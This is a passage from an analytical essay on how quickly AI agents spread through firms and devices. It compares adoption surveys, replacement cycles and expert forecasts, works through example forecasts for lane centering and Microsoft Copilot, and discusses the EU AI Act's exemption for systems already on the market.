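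These projects are also easier to hand over than most of an employee's work. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) points out that the tasks in the index are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole job. An employee often has to find out what the customer wants, whereas a freelance brief already specifies it. Freelancers are also still in demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

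### How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

A national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, and 28% of those with jobs had used it at work. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compares these figures with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three, the earliest point that researchers could measure.

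Chatbots had an advantage in this comparison because PCs and the internet were already widespread. In the early 1980s, someone had to buy an expensive computer before anyone could use it. By 2022, most people had a device and a connection and could try ChatGPT for free. The comparison therefore shows how a technology spreads when it needs no new platform, but it is weaker evidence that people wanted chatbots more than they had wanted computers.

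Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their job by November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Allen also cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey in which 8% of workers used AI daily, and a December 2025 survey by Hartley and colleagues in which a third of the workers who used generative AI did so daily.

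The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (updated in November 2026) tracks three surveys of generative AI use at work. Two show continued growth towards 50% of workers, while the third shows a fall.

Businesses have moved more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that a quarter of American establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures. About 18% of firms had done so at the end of 2025. Those figures imply that roughly 9% of the firms without AI adopted it in a year, by any route. That is faster than Americans replace their cars, but at that pace half of the firms that still lack AI would not have it after about eight more years. Most of them could start using it immediately, but many may have little use for it, since 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

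Firms are also poor at predicting their own adoption. Lichtenberg notes that the 25% was 2.3 percentage points above what firms had expected six months earlier. This is a reason to doubt the forecast by executives in Stanford's data, who expected only a net 4% of firms to go from no AI to some AI over the next three years.

The number of programmers who use coding agents is harder to establish, because the large surveys cover AI or generative AI as a whole. Agents did far more programming in 2026 than before, as the port of Bun illustrates. The Census Bureau's figures give indirect evidence of this growth. Of the firms that used AI around the start of 2026, 41% used it in IT, or about 7% of all firms. By December, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms were using AI for some purpose. Even a count of programmers would miss much of the growth, because someone who tried one agent in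 January and ran ten at once in December would count as one user both times. Allen suggests that the number of tokens people consume, particularly in software engineering, would better measure the intensity of use, and calls for more research on it.

Counting adopters therefore cannot show whether Aschenbrenner's jump has begun. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in a year, while the share of businesses using AI rose by about two-fifths. But a firm that replaced its chatbot with a hundred agents would still count as one business using AI.

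### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of AI use at the end of 2025 gave results between 18% and 78%. The table follows Allen's comparison.

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
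| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Executives | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Executives | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the results differ mainly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Later evidence suggests that this explains less of the gap than Allen thought. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment and gets 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest results. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers the surveys and how they interpret "using AI".

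Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", and TechInformed reports that the new wording almost doubled reported use. For example, a bakery whose bookkeeping program uses AI to sort receipts should have answered no to the old question but yes to the new one, because bookkeeping doesn't produce bread. Allen's figures imply a rise from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from 23% to 33% in professional services. The larger proportional rise in manufacturing makes sense, because a manufacturer's office work has little to do with the goods it makes. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a surge of adoption in late 2025 that mostly did not happen.

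The new question should catch more of the AI built into other software, but only if the person answering knows it is there. The bakery's owner may think of the receipts feature as part of the bookkeeping program. In the last surveys of 2025, 10 to 11% of respondents told the Census Bureau they did not know whether their firm used AI. Surveys of individuals have the same weakness. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the question asked of workers as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that answers to such questions may miss embedded features, such as autocomplete.

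People who open ChatGPT know that they are using AI, but people whose email program sorts their messages may not. Surveys therefore probably undercount bundled AI more than stand-alone AI, which would make the stand-alone route look more important than it is.

Managers can miss AI use too. The Census working paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some employees had evidently started using it without any decision by the firm.

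### Where firms get their AI

The headline American figures don't distinguish firms that subscribed to a chatbot from firms that received AI in a software update. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has asked firms how they obtained their AI, with possible answers that include developing it themselves, paying an outside firm to develop it, and buying ready-made commercial software. But the last category includes AI that was already part of something the firm bought, so it can cover both a chatbot subscription and an agent inside a new accounting system, although only the agent might have had to wait for the firm to replace its old system.

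The surveys of American hospitals and of SAP's customers give a clearer answer because each asked about a specific kind of system and separated its existing supplier from other companies. Hospitals got generative AI more often from other companies than from the developer of their record system, and far more SAP customers used other vendors' AI than SAP's. Both groups are unusual, so we can't infer the national split from their answers.

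None of these surveys measures how much work firms delegate to agents. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) observe in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable global data on the tasks firms delegate to AI do not yet exist, and that a firm may use AI tools without delegating anything economically important to an agent.

Firms' reasons for adopting AI have probably changed along with the ways of getting it. In a Census Bureau survey described by TechInformed, firms that adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 listed upgrading outdated processes among their most common reasons, along with improving quality and automating tasks. For those firms AI was often part of a modernisation project, so it may well have arrived with new equipment or software. A worker can use a chatbot to draft a letter without any such project.

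### Where old systems and regulation still matter

Firms have adopted chatbots and coding agents without waiting to replace their platforms. Regulation hasn't kept firms from using AI either. Finance is heavily regulated, yet 33.9% of its firms used AI in May 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. But using AI somewhere in a bank is much easier than letting an agent change customers' balances.

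In the Census working paper, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. The most common tasks for generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. An employee can do all of these without changing any records in the firm's main systems. The data come from November 2025 to January 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since, so firms may now be using them more widely.

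The same paper gives some evidence that firms cannot simply drop agents in. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. Once the researchers controlled for both factors, workers' own use of AI for their tasks had no significant link with job cuts. This suggests that agents replace labour mainly where firms have reorganised around them, although the findings are correlations and only 2% of firms reported any cuts. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that none of these firms had a true drop-in remote worker at the time.

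A computer-use agent can work in an old system that lacks connections to other software, but weak access controls remain a problem. Suppose an insurer's 1990s claims system has only one type of clerk account, which can read, change and pay claims. The insurer wants an agent that reads claims and drafts decisions but never pays them. A newer system might let an administrator switch off payments for the agent's account. With the old one, the insurer has to build a program that sits between the agent and the system and blocks payments, then show its auditors that it works. That could take months, which is far less time than replacing the system but far more than starting to use a chatbot.

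## Comparing the cases and building a forecast

An insurer's 1990s claims system might delay an agent's deployment by a few months, while a car without the right sensors and steering delays lane centering until the car is scrapped. The table compares the seven current cases by what causes the wait, how long it lasts and how much people use the AI once they have it.

| Case | What ties the AI to the platform | Turnover time | Retrofit | Who decides | Installed against used |
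|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Sensors and controls in the car | About 18 years | Rare, and only on recent cars | Carmakers, then buyers | Emergency braking on in 93% of cars that have it, some lane warnings in 57% |
| Voice assistants and robotaxis | The dashboard system; a specially equipped taxi | About 18 years for private cars, 9 for a busy robotaxi | Gemini can reach 1.4% of American vehicles | GM, Google and the owner; taxi companies and regulators | Perhaps half of eligible owners accept a free update |
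| SAP's business software | SAP's cloud requirement | 15 to 20 years for old systems | Possible, but SAP limits it | SAP, then the firm's management | At least 34 of 198 firms had the cloud version, two or three used SAP's AI |
| Office suites | The price of the add-on | Three-year contracts | Yes, for nearly every account | The vendor, then the employer | 37% of workers given Copilot used it in a given week |
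| PCs and phones | Memory and chips | 5 to 6 years | Only on devices that nearly qualify | The device maker, then the owner | No figures from Apple beyond "most" |
| Hospital records | Access to patient data | Often over 10 years | Yes | The hospital and its record supplier | 73% of hospitals use AI scribes; in one trial, doctors used them in a third of visits |
| Chatbots and coding agents | Nothing beyond accounts and permissions | None | Not needed | The worker or team manager | 41% of workers use generative AI at work, 12% every day |

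### Where replacement sets the pace

Replacement sets the pace of deployment when a feature needs hardware that existing equipment lacks. A software update can't add a radar sensor or more memory, so nearly all cars with lane centering got it at the factory, and the owner of an old iPhone has to buy a newer one to get Apple Intelligence. Replacement explains much less in hospitals, which have gained generative AI far faster than they replace their record systems.

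Certification and supplier policy can keep an agent off the newest units as well as the old ones, as with iPhones bought in mainland China and SAP customers who run S/4HANA on their own servers. These restrictions can also end on a single day, so a smooth curve is the wrong shape for the forecast. If there is a 30% chance each year that SAP will drop its cloud requirement, the chance that it does so within three years is 66%. A forecaster should give a 2029 figure for each outcome, with its probability, because an average of the two would match neither outcome.

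The age of a platform matters little, and a few people's decisions matter more, when the supplier can update the software or an outside agent can work through the old screens. Google put Gemini into nearly every business account on its office suite within months by changing its price list. A forecast that depends on one company's price list can suddenly become wrong, whereas total American car sales are fairly easy to predict because they combine about 16 million separate purchases a year.

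Use falls short of installation in nearly every case, but the gap is smaller when the technology works without any action from the user. Emergency braking needs no attention from the driver, while Copilot and AI scribes help only if somebody remembers to start them. An agent that processes every incoming invoice may be closer to emergency braking, because a manager has to switch it on only once. An agent that waits for instructions will probably be more like Copilot.

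### The steps of a forecast

A forecast of use multiplies four numbers:

people using the agent = N × S × a × u

N is the number of units, S is the share of units with the agent installed, a is the activation rate, and u is the share of active units on which the agent does some work in a given period. The steps below give a value for each.

  1. Choose the unit. A road safety agency needs miles, a chipmaker needs devices, and a union negotiating over jobs needs tasks or hours. The choice can change the answer more than any later step, as Allen's comparison of firms and workers showed. Davis and colleagues point to two American surveys of AI use by firms that differ almost tenfold, and blame the way the surveys were designed.

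  2. Find the eligible vintages. The forecaster should write down what the agent needs, and count the units that have it, before looking at any adoption figures. A vendor's promise of future support doesn't make a unit eligible, as owners of older Teslas found out.

  3. Estimate the turnover, retrofit and stand-alone rates. Past updates are the best guide to retrofits, and the Hyundai and Kia anti-theft software suggests that the rate falls sharply after the first year. Growth in paying customers gives the stand-alone rate. If retrofits and stand-alone adoption run far ahead of replacement, there is no point in refining the turnover figure.

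  4. Apply activation and use. The best rates come from the closest product that somebody has measured. They usually need lowering if the forecast extends beyond early customers, who tend to be keener.

  5. Give a range. Moving one input at a time between a plausible low and a plausible high shows which one matters most. The forecaster should then combine the inputs without assuming that all of them will be at their worst together, and name the published figure that will settle the forecast.

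### Lane centering in 2031

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much American driving will be done by lane centering at the end of 2031. The regulator would first count cars. Some owners add the feature with a kit such as openpilot, but even 300,000 kits would raise the share of cars with it by only 0.1 percentage points, so the forecast can treat the retrofit rate as zero.

HLDI estimated that 5% of vehicles had lane centering in 2023 and forecast 24% for 2029. A straight line between the two gives about 14% for 2026 and a gain of 3.2 points a year. Dividing that gain by the 5.5% turnover rate implies that about 58% of new cars have the feature. If 60% of new cars have it from 2027 to 2031, the share on the road rises by 5 × 5.5% × 60%, or 16.5 points, to about 30%. Scrapping of equipped cars would lower that by a point or two.

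| Input | Central value | Range | Share of vehicles, end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicles that have the feature | 60% | 40% to 90% | 25% to 39% |
| New vehicles sold each year | 16 million | 14 to 17 million | 29% to 32% |

Carmakers' choices change the result by 14 points, whereas even a slump in sales changes it by only two. The upper end deserves some weight because carmakers fitted emergency braking sooner than expected, which made HLDI's early forecasts too low.

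Newer cars are driven more, so with the mileages by age that Litman reports, the 30% of vehicles with lane centering would account for about 40% of miles. Drivers still have to turn the feature on for each trip. If they used it for a quarter of those miles, which is a guess, it would steer for 10% of all American driving. Assuming a tenth or a half instead gives 4% or 20%, while the whole range for new cars gives only 8% to 13%. The regulator would therefore learn more from a study of how often drivers use the system than from a better forecast of car sales.

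### Agents in Microsoft 365 in 2028

For an office suite, the natural unit is the paid account. Suppose an investor asks how many people will have an agent in Microsoft 365 do some work for them in a typical week at the end of 2028. Nearly all of the 470 million accounts are eligible, because Microsoft runs the software. Contracts would not limit adoption much either. Even if customers could add Copilot only when a three-year contract ended, two-thirds of them would get the chance by the end of 2028.

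The number of Copilot seats that employers buy matters much more. Microsoft reported more than 30 million in July 2026, after adding about 10 million in a quarter. Ten more quarters at that pace would bring the total to 130 million. Towards the end of the randomised trial, about 37% of workers with Copilot used it in a given week. Some people only ask questions or read summaries, so suppose half of the weekly users give an agent a task. That would be 24 million people (130 million × 37% × 50%), or about 5% of accounts.

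| Input | Central value | Range | People using an agent in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot seats | 130 million | 80 million (5 million more a quarter) to 170 million (doubling every year) | 15 to 31 million |
| Seats in use each week | 37% | 20% to 60% | 13 to 39 million |
| Weekly users who use an agent | 50% | 20% to 80% | 10 to 38 million |

Multiplying the three low values gives 3 million people, and multiplying the three high ones gives 82 million. Both extremes are unlikely, because errors in different inputs partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the range is about 7 to 50 million. (The calculation takes the logarithm of each result's ratio to the central 24 million, adds the squares for the low results and for the high ones separately, and takes the square roots.)

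The share of weekly users who use an agent affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. A change in Microsoft's prices could matter more than all three inputs. If the company followed Google and included Copilot in every plan, all 470 million accounts would have it. Many people would not have asked for it, but if only 20% used it each week and half of those used an agent, that would still be 47 million people, about twice the central figure. The forecast should include this as a separate scenario. Neither calculation uses the age of anyone's computer or software.

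### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications, the programs that firms use to run their business, would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The forecast is a share of applications, so it describes the availability of agents. A vendor that adds an agent to a program raises the share before any customer has installed it. The share could therefore rise more than eightfold in 16 months even though firms often keep such programs for ten years or more.

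The forecast is hard to score, even with less than four weeks of the year left, because the press release does not list the applications it covers. It also later changes the figure to "up to 40%", which any lower number would satisfy. Gartner warns of "agentwashing", or calling an AI assistant an agent when it cannot operate without human input. A generous count could reach 40% partly by including these relabelled assistants.

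The largest vendors have added agents to their products, including Microsoft's agent mode and SAP's Joule agents. If applications were weighted by number of users, 40% would be quite plausible. Small vendors probably lag behind, so the figure could easily be lower if every application counted equally.

Even if the forecast is correct, an investor could learn little from it about use. In the invented example of the expense-claims agent, 3% of the people who could have had it used it. At that rate, if 40% of applications had agents, about 1% of users would use them. Gartner's later predictions are more relevant to replacement cycles. It expects a third of "user experiences" to move from applications to agents by 2028. People would then seldom see the program behind the agent, and the program's age would matter less to them.

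### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks specialists for forecasts precise enough to check. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy, and the median expert expects AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's figures for earlier years are 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to the Manifold prediction market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*

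The median expert's forecast for 2025 was too low. The share reached 5.7% by the end of that year, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. It had been about 4.1% in November 2024, so the median expert had expected almost no growth. Adding 1.6 points every year would bring the share to about 14% in 2030, while continued growth of 39% a year would bring it to 30%. The experts' 2030 forecast of 18% is closer to the 14%.

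Hours are a better unit than adopters because they rise when the same people use AI more. But they may still leave out much of what agents do. If an agent works through the night on a task that an employee set in two minutes, that adds only two minutes of AI-assisted working time. Unless the survey changes, growth in measured hours could slow even as agents do more work.

Forecasts also differ for robotaxis. The panel's median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expected 8%. Privately owned cars could still change very slowly under either forecast, because a few companies could supply that many trips with a small fleet.

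Panel members have since raised their expectations modestly, after nine months of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average forecast among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

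Todd's scorecard suggests that forecasters were most wrong about capabilities and revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. AI revenue can grow without a large effect on output because the tokens customers buy raise output only when customers get something valuable from them.

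Economists disagree mainly about that last step. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement came more from their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that economists in the study saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet forecast growth only slightly above the recent trend. In their written explanations, they cited slow diffusion.

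### Does organisational change set the pace?

The best-known statement of this expectation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products that use them and the decision to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but they expect the effects on the economy to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

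Old equipment plays little part in their explanation for slow adoption. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can work out new business models. In the formula above, that delay mostly affects activation and use. The Copilot trial supports this, because use differed twelvefold between firms with the same product.

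By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. For example, AI may find new medicines faster while clinical trials still take years, and Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the trials could be faster too. In a forecast, a bottleneck is therefore another input with a range, because a regulator or a firm's management can ease it.

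They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Reorganising a company is also open-ended, because no test suite like Bun's can show whether a purchasing department works better than it did last year.

The opposing side expects capable agents to speed up organisational change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that organisations slow diffusion, especially in safety-critical fields, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to understate AI's impact. A more specific reply, based on the remote-worker argument, is that much of organisational change is ordinary work, such as documenting procedures, connecting systems, rewriting programs and preparing training, and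 that agents can do more of it every year. On this view, a delay measured in 2024 is a poor guide to 2029.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the delay is work that agents could do. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to reorganise around an agent, of which 14 are work that agents could do and 10 are spent waiting for negotiations, approvals and managers' decisions. If agents did their part ten times as fast, the change would take 11.4 months, and even infinitely fast agents could not get it below 10. If only 4 of the 24 months were waiting, the same tenfold speed-up would bring the total down to 6. Both sides could therefore agree on every fact about the agents and still forecast very different dates, because they disagree about how much of the delay is waiting.

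Some firms could avoid the change. A new insurer could design its procedures around agents from the start, with no old habits or claims system to replace, and take customers from slower rivals. AI would then spread through insurance as fast as new firms displace old ones, which is itself a kind of replacement cycle.

Organisational delay is the safer assumption for forecasts two or three years ahead, because the measured rates of use already reflect it. The case for assuming shorter delays is stronger for longer forecasts, since most of those measurements date from before agents could do much of the reorganising. The most useful new evidence would be data on how long firms take to go from buying an agent to relying on it, recorded separately for each year's buyers. If buyers in 2027 took half as long as buyers in 2025, that would support assuming shorter delays.

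### Laws that exempt systems already in use

A law can lengthen a replacement cycle by treating old systems more leniently than new ones. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, education and access to essential services. Under the original wording of Article 111, as reproduced on the website Springlex, a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules took effect has to meet these duties only if it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design.

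The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October. The delay gives suppliers 16 or 24 more months to put exempt systems on the market.

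The exemption covers designs as well as individual copies. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the date, other units of the same type and model are exempt too. This is much looser than the American rule on emergency braking, which will apply to every new car built after its deadline. A European supplier could apparently sell a copy of its 2027 hiring program in 2030 without meeting the new duties. A customer who replaced an old system with that copy would gain no protection by doing so.

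The exemption can also discourage improvements. Suppose a redesign would earn a supplier €200,000 a year, and meeting the high-risk rules would cost a one-time €500,000. Without the exemption, the supplier must pay the €500,000 anyway to stay on the market, so the redesign is worth making immediately. With the exemption, the redesign triggers the cost and takes two and a half years to pay for itself. The supplier might prefer to make small updates that do not count as significant, or to launch a rough version before December 2027 to secure the exemption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and Article 111 "a loophole", according to the website Agent Liability EU.

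The exemption has limits. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI apply whatever the age of the system, and the original text requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Large customers may also refuse to buy a program that does not meet the current rules. Fast progress in AI makes the exemption less useful, since few firms will want a hiring agent that still runs on a language model from 2027. It therefore matters whether swapping in a new model counts as one of the "significant changes" that end the exemption. If it does not, customers could have up-to-date agents outside the rules for years, but if it does, some suppliers will keep the old model for longer than they otherwise would.
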